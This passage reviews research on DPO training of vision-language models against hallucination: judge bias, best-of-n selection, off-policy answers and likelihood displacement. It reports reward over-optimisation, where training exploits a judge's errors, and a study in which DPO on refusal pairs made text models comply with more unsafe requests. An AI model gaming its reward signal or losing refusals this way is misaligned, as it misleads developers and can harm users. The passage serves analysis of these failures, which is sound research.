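A trained model can carry such a preference into later tests. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of using a judge related to the model that supplied the training data. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a text model, on data from GPT-4o and another on data from Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o and Gemini then each judged the two trained copies, or students, against each other. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two judges.

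When students imitated answers written by their teachers, the leakage score was 23.6%. For a student with an average win rate of 50%, that would mean a win rate of about 62% when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other judge did. Li and colleagues then tried judge-labelled DPO, in which the teacher only picked the better of two answers the student had written. The score fell to 5.2%, equivalent to win rates of about 53% and 47% for the same student.

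Labels therefore seem to pass on much less of a judge's preferences than full answers do. But the comparison covers only one student model and one pair of teachers, and leakage varied a lot between teachers. Leakage was close to zero when students imitated answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

The bias seems to depend mainly on style and format. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier told the three groups of students apart with 82.4% accuracy. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced leakage between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their format had nearly the same effect.

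Choosing a judge from a different model family avoids the most direct form of this bias. If that isn't possible, a human-checked sample can help. Li and colleagues used a held-out set to adjust a judge's scores, which reduced the excess of errors favouring related models from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points. Changing the judge's prompt didn't help.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the judge overrates as well as good ones. Suppose that the judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of four answers then has an average score of 1.46, of which 0.73 is quality and 0.73 is error. With 200 answers, the average is 3.88, of which 1.94 is quality and 1.94 is error. The answer picked from 200 is therefore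 better on average than the one picked from four, but its score also overstates its quality by more.

Rare but serious errors are more dangerous. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a convincing invention that earns it the highest score. A sample of four answers will include such an answer 4% of the time, but a sample of 200 will include one 87% of the time. With the larger sample, most of the answers that DPO trains the model to prefer would therefore contain inventions.

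Picking the lowest-scoring answer likewise often picks one that the judge underrates. This may be another reason why Xiao and colleagues got worse results when they used the lowest-scoring of 200 answers as the rejected answer. They found no similar harm from using the highest-scoring one as the chosen answer, so their reward model's errors on top-scoring answers were apparently mild for general text prompts.

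Combining judges reduces errors that the judges do not share, an approach that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies to reward models. If $k$ judges are equally accurate and each pair of judges has errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging their scores multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors would cut the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would fall only to 60%, and adding more judges could never bring it below 50%. Five judges that all favour detailed answers will still favour them after averaging.

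### Over-optimisation

Training can exploit a judge's errors, just as selecting from many samples can. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this with two reward models. A "gold" model stood in for people and labelled the data used to train a second, imperfect model. They optimised answers for the second model's score and tracked how the gold score changed. Further optimisation can keep raising the second model's score while the gold score falls, which is known as reward over-optimisation.

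Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO has this problem even though it trains no separate reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. The researchers used seven values of $\beta$, since a lower value lets the policy move further from the reference model.

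Quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away. With the weakest constraints, it peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, was less affected. The results fit a formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

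where $R$ is the quality gained and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and at 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has disappeared.

In DPO and SLiC training, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly was a good predictor of the model's quality. A developer therefore needs to evaluate the model's answers during training to know when to stop.

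Wrong labels are only part of the cause, since people had labelled the summaries. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the DPO loss leaves much of the policy's behaviour undetermined. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data contain two contradictory labels, which an inconsistent judge can create. One label ranks the first answer above the second, and the other ranks the second above the first. The loss is lowest when the first two answers have the same log-ratio, whatever its value. If the answers start with equal probabilities, a policy that splits its probability between these two minimises the loss, and so, in the limit, does one that always gives the third answer, which no one has judged.

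### Repeated rounds of labelling and training

Developers often repeat the process, with the newly trained policy writing the answers for the next round. If each round also uses that policy as the new reference model, a fixed judge's bias accumulates. Under the idealised DPO formula, the policy after $K$ rounds is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,K\,(r(x,y)+b(x,y))/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, overrating an answer by 0.1 makes it 2.7 times too probable after one round, and 20 times too probable after three if each round uses the previous round's model as its reference. Three such rounds have the same effect as one round with a third of the original $\beta$. Keeping the original model as the reference avoids this build-up. Random errors matter less because they change from round to round.

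Updating the judge can help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeated reinforcement learning with reward models that came closer to a gold model over successive rounds. Over-optimisation became less severe, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the problem never disappeared. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust option, although it limited how far the policy could improve. These results may not apply to repeated DPO with an unchanged judge, because that judge scores new answers each round with the same biases.

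## Why can training fail even when the labels are right?

Even if a judge labels every preference pair correctly, a vision-language model could still hallucinate after DPO. The chosen answer may be one the model would almost never write. Training may lower the probability of both answers instead of raising that of the chosen one. The model may also learn which answer to prefer from the text alone.

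### Answers the model would almost never write

DPO's optimal policy only reweights the reference model's answers, so an answer's final probability depends on its starting probability. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude that DPO can "never" learn a chosen answer whose probability under the reference model is close to zero. This would affect many hallucination datasets, because their chosen answers often come from a person or a stronger model. Such answers are off-policy, and the model in training may be very unlikely to write them.

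Yang and colleagues derive their conclusion from the penalty in DPO's underlying objective. An answer $y$ adds

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

to the KL divergence. If the policy gave the answer a fixed probability while the reference probability shrank towards zero, this term would grow without limit. Yu and colleagues, who build preference pairs with a hallucination classifier, reason from the optimal policy instead. They point out that a near-zero probability multiplied by a bounded weight is still near zero.

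Both arguments describe the limit where an answer starts with zero probability. Real models do not reach it because they give every token some probability. Nearly all long answers also have tiny probabilities, including those the model itself writes. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a 60% probability, the whole answer has a probability below $10^{-22}$. The effect on training therefore depends on how much less probable the off-policy answer is than the model's usual ones.

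Suppose the model gives each token of a corrected answer, also 100 tokens long, a probability of 40%. The corrected answer's log-probability is then about 41 lower than the usual answer's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy makes the two equally probable if the corrected answer's reward is 4.1 higher, which means people prefer it 98% of the time. If they prefer it 90% of the time, its reward is only 2.2 higher, and it remains about 100 million times less probable than the usual answer. An unfamiliar answer can therefore become more probable than a familiar one only if people almost always prefer it.

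Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels for a pair can't disagree. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and in practice the length of training and the learning rate limit how large the margin gets.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a single training step raises an off-policy answer's implicit reward so much that the pair loses its influence. But in their own measurements on 200 heavily revised answers, DPO barely changed the average log-probability per token, so the implicit rewards of those answers cannot have become large. A simpler explanation is the learning rate, which peaked at $10^{-6}$ for DPO and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for the supervised training they compared it with.

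### Teaching the corrected answers first

Yang and colleagues' remedy, On-Policy Alignment, first makes the model more likely to generate the corrected answers, then applies DPO. They used GPT-4V to find hallucinations in the model's own answers to about 4,800 prompts and correct them with as few changes as possible. They then trained the model to imitate both the corrected answers and reference answers from an existing dataset. They used the resulting model as both the starting policy and the reference model for DPO.

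The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucination on AMBER and Object HalBench, and the percentage of an image's objects that AMBER descriptions cover.

| LLaVA-1.5 model | Training | AMBER | AMBER coverage | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| 7B | Imitation only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| 7B | DPO only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| 7B | Imitation, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
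| 13B | None | 31.8 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| 13B | Imitation only | 21.4 | 54.1 | 31.3 |
| 13B | DPO only | 27.5 | 50.4 | 32.7 |
| 13B | Imitation, then DPO | 12.8 | 48.3 | 16.3 |

Imitation followed by DPO worked best, but DPO alone also reduced hallucination, and for the smaller model it did at least as well as imitation alone. DPO alone may have worked mainly by teaching the model to avoid the rejected answers, which were its own. The combined method also includes an extra stage of training on accurate answers, so its advantage over DPO alone may not come from familiarity with the chosen answers. Researchers could test this by training the model to imitate other accurate answers before running DPO on the same pairs.

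In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues raise a different objection to training on answers from stronger models. They argue that a model learns to guess when it trains on details it cannot make out, as Sun and colleagues also argue in their criticism of imitation.

### A flaw in the single-token argument

Yu and colleagues support their case with a proof about a single token. Suppose the model's most probable next word is a hallucination, and training imitates a reference answer that has a different word in that position. They claim that the gap in probability between the hallucinated word and any correct word other than the reference answer's never shrinks.

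The proof's own update equations imply the opposite. If a hallucinated word has a probability of 60%, and the reference word and another correct word have 20% each, a small training step (0.1 in the proof's units) lowers the hallucinated word to 57.8%, raises the reference word to 22.2% and leaves the other correct word at 20.0%. The gap between the hallucinated word and the other correct word falls from 40 points to about 38.

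With small enough training steps, a weaker claim still holds, namely that the hallucinated word stays at least as probable as the other correct word. But the reference word can become more probable than both, which is enough to correct the error. The proof also covers only imitation, with the network's internal features held fixed. DPO differs because it also lowers the probability of the rejected answer, which may contain the hallucinated word.

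### Training a classifier to find clean answers

Yu and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the proof. They first had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer questions from an existing dataset. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, then rated each response from 0 to 6 by comparing it with a reference answer. The three lowest ratings mean the response contains a hallucination. Yu and colleagues used 8,400 of these labelled responses to train their judge, a classifier based on Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from 2024.

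The classifier's training labels came from DeepSeek-V3, which had no access to the images. It may have marked true details as hallucinations when the reference answer omitted them, although its instructions warned against this. The grader in MMHal-Bench also works from text and uses a scale from 0 to 6, so the classifier may have learned a standard unusually close to that benchmark's.

The policy then trains in two rounds. The first uses the reference answer as the chosen response and a hallucinated response from the model as the rejected one. This round is off-policy and is mainly meant to make the model's answers longer. In the second, the updated model writes five answers to each prompt, and the classifier picks the chosen and rejected answers from these.

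Yu and colleagues discarded a prompt if the classifier judged all five answers clean or all five hallucinated. The prompts came from RLHF-V and VLFeedback, and the final training set had 6,400 pairs for each model. The procedure can be repeated, with the updated model generating new answers each round.

The loss also gives each pair a weight that depends on its current margin $m$:

$$w(m) = \frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{m})(1+\nu e^{-m})} + \frac{2}{\nu+1}, \qquad \nu = 3.$$

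The first term is the probability of a tie in the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. The weight is 1 at a margin of 0, about 0.75 at a margin of 2 in either direction, and close to 0.5 at very large margins. Pairs that the policy orders confidently therefore count less, whether or not it agrees with the label. Those where it confidently disagrees may be mislabelled.

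### When the better answer is still wrong

The better of two answers can still contain a hallucination, which DPO would then make more probable, so discarding prompts with no hallucination-free answer matters.

A preference pair may fail to correct an error that appears in both answers, such as a sink that isn't in the image. If the answers are identical up to and including the error, the terms for those tokens cancel in the DPO loss, and the pair does nothing to correct it. If the text before the error differs, the terms don't cancel exactly, and training could make the error more or less likely.

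Yu and colleagues compared several versions of the second round for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucination.

| Training | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 61 |
| First round only | 48.7 | 50 |
| Second round, reference answers as chosen | 24.3 | 48 |
| Second round, sampled answers, no prompts discarded | 19.0 | 65 |
| Second round, sampled answers, prompts discarded | 13.7 | 34 |
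| Full method, with reweighting | 12.3 | 30 |

Discarding prompts roughly halved the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench, even though it also nearly halved the amount of training data. Without this step, the rate was slightly higher than before training, but only by about four questions out of 96. The result supports the argument about hallucinated chosen answers, but the step also removed prompts for which every answer was clean, which may explain part of the improvement.

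The comparison between reference answers and sampled answers is better matched than the one by Yang and colleagues, because both versions use the plain DPO loss and only the chosen answers differ. The model hallucinated in 13.7% of Object HalBench responses after training on sampled answers, against 24.3% after training on reference answers. The difference is about 32 responses out of 300, too many to put down to chance. The reference answers may also differ in length and style, so their low probability may not be the only cause of the gap. Training on reference answers still halved the rate left by the first round, which contradicts the claim that off-policy answers have almost no effect.

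Reweighting reduced the number of hallucinated responses by about four on each benchmark, which could easily be chance.

Yu and colleagues report that the full method reduced hallucination by 50.8% on MMHal-Bench, from 61% to 30%, and by 79.5% on Object HalBench. The 79.5% matches the average of two relative reductions, 77.6% in responses with a hallucinated object and 81.3% in the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. Coverage on AMBER fell from 51.6% to 48.6%, so the model also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the images.

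### Likelihood displacement

Even when both answers are sampled from the policy, DPO can make the chosen one less probable, because the loss also falls when both answers lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' average log-probability during successful training. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, but the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning.

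Razin and colleagues showed this with text models and single-token answers. Each prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred answers, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to a low of 1%, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more probable. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 99% to 3%, but this was harmless because variants such as "yes" took its place.

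The explanation lies in how a language model picks its next token. The network computes a vector $h$ for the context, and every token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$. The inner product of the two is the token's score, and a higher score means a higher probability. For a pair of single-token answers, a DPO step moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, from the rejected token's vector towards the chosen one's. If the step has size $s$ and the token vectors stay fixed, the score of any token $z$ changes by

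$$s\,\langle W_z,\; W_w - W_l\rangle.$$

Suppose the vectors are single numbers, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Going from "Never" to "No" is a step of +1, so the score of "Never" changes by $-2s$, that of "No" by $-s$ and that of "Yes" by $+s$. The model has learned to prefer "No" to "Never", as intended, but the score of "Yes" has risen the most.

If the starting probabilities are 85% for "No", 5% for "Never" and 10% for "Yes", a step with $s = 2$ lowers "No" to about 13% and raises "Yes" to 86%. The DPO loss still falls, because "No" goes from 17 times as probable as "Never" to about 126 times.

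Longer answers also bring in the vectors that the network computes at each position. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen answer and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score,

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2,$$

and predict that pairs with higher scores cause more displacement. They tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The order of the groups by score matched their order by displacement exactly, and in the groups with the lowest scores the chosen answers became more probable.

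Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Training on two nearly identical descriptions that differ by one invented object therefore does not necessarily cause displacement.

### How training on refusals can make a model less safe

In safety training, displacement can move probability from refusals to harmful answers. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to each unsafe request. A judge model classified every answer as a refusal or not, and a refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both answers were the same type, a reward model chose between them.

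The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO on these data lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out of training. Choosing the preferred answer at random when both were refusals or both were harmful gave similar results, so the reward model's choices did not cause the drop. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs with two harmful answers.

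Removing pairs with similar answers worked best. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rate fell again. Most of the removed pairs had two answers of the same type. A rule that requires a minimum gap between safety scores, like the one in LLM-jp-4, would also remove pairs of refusals with equal scores. Training on another set of human-labelled pairs, whose answers were more distinct, caused no displacement either.

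Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the chosen answer also prevented the fall, though it raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. All of these models were text-only. The same risk is plausible for a vision-language model that already refuses most harmful requests, because it would also produce many pairs in which both answers are refusals.

Developers of vision-language models have used a related remedy called an anchor. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found that DPO often made chosen answers less probable in these models too, and added the term

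$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_w - \delta),$$

where $\Delta_w$ is the chosen answer's log-ratio and $\delta$ is 0 by default. With $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give the same DPO loss as log-ratios of −1 and −6. The anchor term is 0.60 in the first case and 0.74 in the second, so the total loss now favours raising the chosen answer's probability. This is a penalty and not a guarantee, because a large enough gain elsewhere in the loss can still outweigh it.

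Yang and colleagues use the same anchor. Removing it from their method for LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination only from 11.6% to 13.2%, but raised the share in which the model got stuck repeating itself from 0.6% to 6.7%.

### Learning the preference from the text alone

A model can order every pair correctly without using the image if the chosen answers have a recognisable style. Wang and colleagues tested for this by training Bunny-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs with the images removed. The pairs came from Silkie, a dataset with answers from 12 vision-language models. On MMHal-Bench, the model scored as well as one trained with the images, or slightly better.

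The images therefore made no measurable difference to the effect of DPO on this model. But that effect was small with or without them. Training with the images lowered the hallucination rate only from 58% to 56%, so the test shows only that removing them did not weaken an already small effect. Other preference pairs might give a different result.

To make the image matter, Wang and colleagues add a comparison in which only the image changes. The question and the chosen answer $y_w$ stay the same, and the model must give the answer a higher implicit reward with the original image $v$ than with a damaged version $v'$:

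$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v',q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid v',q)}\right).$$

Here $q$ is the question, and random cropping produces the damaged image. If training changed the answer's probability equally for both images, the two terms would cancel and the loss would stay at its starting value of $\log 2$. Changes in style cannot lower the loss, because the answer text is the same for both images. The model could still lower the loss without learning to check details, by giving long answers less probability whenever an image looks badly cropped.

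The full method, mDPO, adds this term and the anchor to the standard DPO loss. The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucination on each benchmark, and AMBER's coverage.

| Model | Training | MMHal-Bench | Object HalBench | AMBER | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B | None | 58 | 43.0 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| Bunny-3B | DPO | 56 | 44.3 | 58.9 | 74.1 |
| Bunny-3B | mDPO | 42 | 27.0 | 37.7 | 67.4 |
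| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 57 | 54.7 | 34.7 | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO | 65 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | 54 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 52.4 |

Both versions trained on the same pairs, so the labels cannot explain the difference. Some of Bunny's improvement came from mentioning fewer objects. LLaVA's coverage was slightly higher than before training, which makes its lower hallucination rates on AMBER and Object HalBench more convincing. Human experts comparing Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench rated mDPO's as better or equally good in 89% of cases.

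These results do not separate the effects of the image term and the anchor. Yang and colleagues separated them in their own method, using a damaged image with 30% of its pixels masked. Without the image term, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate rose from 11.6% to 15.4% on AMBER, but only from 13.0% to 14.7% on Object HalBench. Repetition increased more, from 0.6% to 15.7% of AMBER descriptions. The image term seems to have both kept training stable and made the model rely more on the picture.

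### Context blindness

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, ask whether a model's preference grows stronger when it receives more information. Their measure, the Contextual Preference Gain (CPG), is the difference between the DPO margin $m$ with the full input $x$ and the margin with a reduced input $x'$:

$$\text{CPG} = m(x) - m(x').$$

In Ko and colleagues' main tests, the full input is an image, a question and an accurate caption. The reduced input keeps the image but not the caption. After training with DPO or either of two variants, the CPG was close to zero for most pairs, which they call context blindness. Models with a higher CPG tended to hallucinate less.

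A CPG close to zero doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignores the image. A model that could see everything in the picture would also have a CPG close to zero, because it would gain nothing from a caption that repeated what it saw. The correlation between CPG and hallucination suggests that CPG measures something useful, but models that differ in CPG also differ in how they were trained.

Ko and colleagues' method, C²-DPO, adds two terms to the loss. The first, $-\log\sigma(\text{CPG})$, rewards a larger margin when the caption is present. The second, the ordinary DPO loss without the caption, stops the model from increasing the CPG by getting worse at ordering the answers when the caption is missing. The table compares the method with DPO on the same pairs, with and without captions, again as percentages of responses with a hallucination.

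| Model | Training | Object HalBench | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO without captions | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | DPO with captions | 5.9 | 14.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | C²-DPO | 4.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | None | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | DPO without captions | 6.0 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | DPO with captions | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | C²-DPO | 1.6 | 16.1 |

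Most of the improvement over plain DPO came from putting captions in the training prompts, not from the new terms. Ko and colleagues report that C²-DPO reduced Qwen2-VL-2B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by a further 36%, from 2.5% to 1.6%, or about three responses in a test of the usual 300. They also claim a 60% reduction in hallucinated object mentions, but their figures show a fall from 1.6% to 1.0%, which is 37.5%.

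Training Qwen2-VL-2B with plain DPO raised the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination from 35.5% to 39.9%, but lowered the share of object mentions that were false from 6.2% to 4.2%. Both can happen at once if the descriptions mention more objects.

C²-DPO's new terms made a clearer difference when the captions were unreliable. When Ko and colleagues masked captions with a probability of 50% during training, Qwen2-VL-2B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 13.0% with DPO and 8.4% with C²-DPO.

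## Does training on judge-labelled pairs reduce hallucination?

Training on judge-labelled pairs usually reduces hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, the 2023 model used in most of the published experiments. The reported reductions range from almost nothing to four-fifths, depending on the judge and the benchmark. Part of the reduction often comes from the model mentioning fewer of the objects in the picture. There is less evidence on stronger models, and some of their gains are too small to distinguish from chance.

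### RLAIF-V: checking an answer claim by claim

Small open models are poor judges of a whole description, so *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the judge a series of small questions instead. The judge used to train LLaVA-1.5-7B was LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 34 billion parameters.

For each instruction, the policy samples several answers with the same settings and different random seeds, so the answers share a style and differ mainly in content. A language model splits each answer into single factual claims, leaving out opinions. Each claim then becomes a yes/no question, so that "The clock reads around 11:20" turns into "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The judge receives the image and the question, and its probabilities for "yes" and "no" decide whether the claim stands. An answer's score is minus the number of claims that fail:

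$$S(y) = -\,\#\{\,c \in y : p_{\text{no}}(c) > p_{\text{yes}}(c)\,\}.$$

Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, but Yu and colleagues drew at most two pairs per instruction. They dropped pairs whose chosen answer was too short, until the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differed by less than one word. They ran four rounds of labelling and DPO, each with 4,000 instructions and fresh answers from the latest version of the model, for a total of at most 32,000 pairs.

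After training, 10.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on Object HalBench contained a hallucinated object, down from 54.5% and slightly below the judge's own rate of 12.6%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 63.5% to 32.3%. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, later ran their own test of the released model on Object HalBench and found a similar fall, from 51.4% to 9.4%.

Human annotators found a smaller improvement. On 146 prompts from the two benchmarks, the number of answers with any hallucination fell from 98 to 65, a relative reduction of 34%, compared with 81% on Object HalBench. Object HalBench counts only invented objects, while the annotators could mark any kind of error, so RLAIF-V apparently removed most invented objects but left many other errors.

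Splitting answers into claims was essential. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues asked the same judge for one overall score per answer. People agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% for claim-by-claim checking. Counting pairs of equally good answers as agreement raised both figures. Training on the overall scores left the Object HalBench rate almost unchanged at 53.1%, while training on the claim-based labels reduced it to 20.6%.

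The method also worked without a stronger judge. When OmniLMM, an open model with 12 billion parameters, labelled its own answers, its hallucination rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench and from 52.7% to 35.6% in the human evaluation. This may be because a model answers a direct question about one detail more accurately than it writes a long description, so it can use its short answers to correct its descriptions.

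### RoVRM: a reward model trained partly on text

Wang, Gan and colleagues, in *RoVRM*, trained a conventional reward model, which gives a whole answer one score. Comparisons of answers about images are scarce and comparisons of text answers are plentiful, so they began with text. Their reward model starts as a copy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and learns in three phases:

- 20,000 pairs of answers to text-only prompts
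- 10,000 pairs about images, with a written caption in place of each image
- the roughly 83,000 pairs with images in the RLAIF-V dataset.

For each of the first two phases, they selected pairs that were likely to be useful in the next phase. They computed each candidate pair's gradient, which shows how training on that pair would change the reward model, and measured its average distance from the gradients of a sample of pairs from the next phase. They kept the candidates with the smallest average distances.

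Wang and colleagues use the finished reward model to pick the best of eight answers at inference and as the reward in reinforcement learning, not to label pairs for DPO. Picking the best of eight lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions containing a hallucination from 37.1% to 23.9%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 23.4%. With a reward model trained on the image pairs alone, both figures were about 29%. Adding the text pairs therefore improved the reward model, although it learned what counts as a visual error from RLAIF-V's labels.

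Wang and colleagues also tried DPO without the reward model. Plain DPO lowered the AMBER rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 37.1% to 22.2%, and adding the text and caption phases lowered it to 17.6%. For the 13B version, the rate fell from 37.2% to 15.7% with plain DPO and to 12.8% with the added phases. Since the image pairs came from RLAIF-V, these runs are further evidence, from a different research group, that training on its labels reduces hallucination.

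Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on text alone could guide a vision-language model, but with worse results, especially in reinforcement learning. SynthAlign relies on a text-only reward model as its judge.

### SynthAlign: a text judge for answers about images

In *Synth-Align*, Wijaya, Nguyen and Cheung (2024) generate the images as well as the answers. Their method, SynthAlign, was called PDS-DPO in its first release. GPT-4 writes image prompts on ten topics, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes four images for each, varying how closely it follows the prompt. ImageReward, a model trained on human ratings of generated images, picks the best of the four. GPT-4o then uses the image prompt to write a question about the image.

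Open models from the LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL families supply four answers to each question. Wijaya and colleagues mainly train LLaVA-1.5, for which these answers are off-policy. The reward model ArmoRM scores the answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one, with no minimum gap between their scores. The main dataset has 9,000 pairs, and DPO training makes two passes through it.

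The formula for the score is

$$s_{y_j} = R_{\text{resp}}(y_j),$$

where $y_j$ is an answer. Read literally, ArmoRM receives neither the image nor the question. The missing question may be only a shortcut in the notation, because the formula for ImageReward also omits the picture prompt, even though Wijaya and colleagues say that ImageReward checks how well a picture matches its prompt. The missing image is real. ArmoRM is built on Llama-3-8B, a text model, and the procedure has no step that gives it a caption. It therefore could not check an answer against the picture.

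If ArmoRM did receive the questions, it would have had some information about the images. One published example has a question about what passengers see from a metro train as it crosses a river, with skyscrapers in the distance. The rejected answer includes speculation about boats, riverbanks and greenery. The chosen answer is shorter and mentions only the train, the bridge, the river and the skyline. A judge can penalise such speculation without seeing the picture.

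### Why SynthAlign's results conflict

On MMHal-Bench, SynthAlign's gain looks as large as RLAIF-V's. SynthAlign lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate from 51.0% to 25.0%, or from about 49 questions to 24. On AMBER, the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image fell only from 7.7% to 7.5%, and coverage fell from 51.6% to 49.7%.

The MMHal-Bench figure can't be taken as a measure of general truthfulness. On that benchmark, the trained model is slightly ahead of GPT-4V, at 28.1%. On AMBER, GPT-4V had a lower share of false mentions (4.6%) than the trained model and covered far more of the objects (67.1%). MMHal-Bench's grading model may, like ArmoRM, give higher scores to precise text without speculation, whereas a change of style is less likely to help on AMBER.

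Greater caution would also produce this pattern, because some MMHal-Bench questions ask about things that are not in the picture. The POPE results point the same way. Accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.6% and precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, from 89.1% to 97.8%. Let $t$ be the share of present objects that the model confirms and $f$ the share of absent objects that it wrongly confirms. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, so

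$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1+t-f}{2}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{t}{t+f}.$$

Solving these gives $t \approx 0.82$ and $f \approx 0.10$ before training, and $t \approx 0.77$ and $f \approx 0.02$ afterwards. The trained model answers "yes" far less often when the object is absent, but also less often when it is present.

The Object HalBench results are stranger. The share of answers with a hallucinated object fell from 66.8% to 40.7%, while the share of object mentions that were hallucinated nearly doubled, from 12.7% to 24.8%. Both can be true only if the answers changed a great deal. Let $s$ be the first share and $i$ the second. If answers contain $m$ object mentions on average, and answers with a hallucination contain $h$ false ones, then

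$$i = \frac{s\,h}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m}{h} = \frac{s}{i}.$$

This ratio falls from 5.3 before training to 1.6 after. For that to happen, the trained model would have to mention less than a third as many objects per answer, make more than three times as many false mentions in each faulty answer, or do some of both. Neither change is likely, because coverage and false mentions on AMBER are both nearly unchanged.

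Different evaluation set-ups are a better explanation. In the same table, the ratio is between 1.3 and 1.7 for every model trained with SynthAlign and for the untrained LLaVA-1.6. For the untrained LLaVA-1.5 and the six other models listed, it is between 3.3 and 5.8. Wijaya and colleagues probably measured the first group themselves and copied the second group's results from other papers. Their two tables also give different POPE accuracies for the untrained LLaVA-1.5 (86.1% and 85.9%) and for a rival method, POVID (86.9% and 84.8%).

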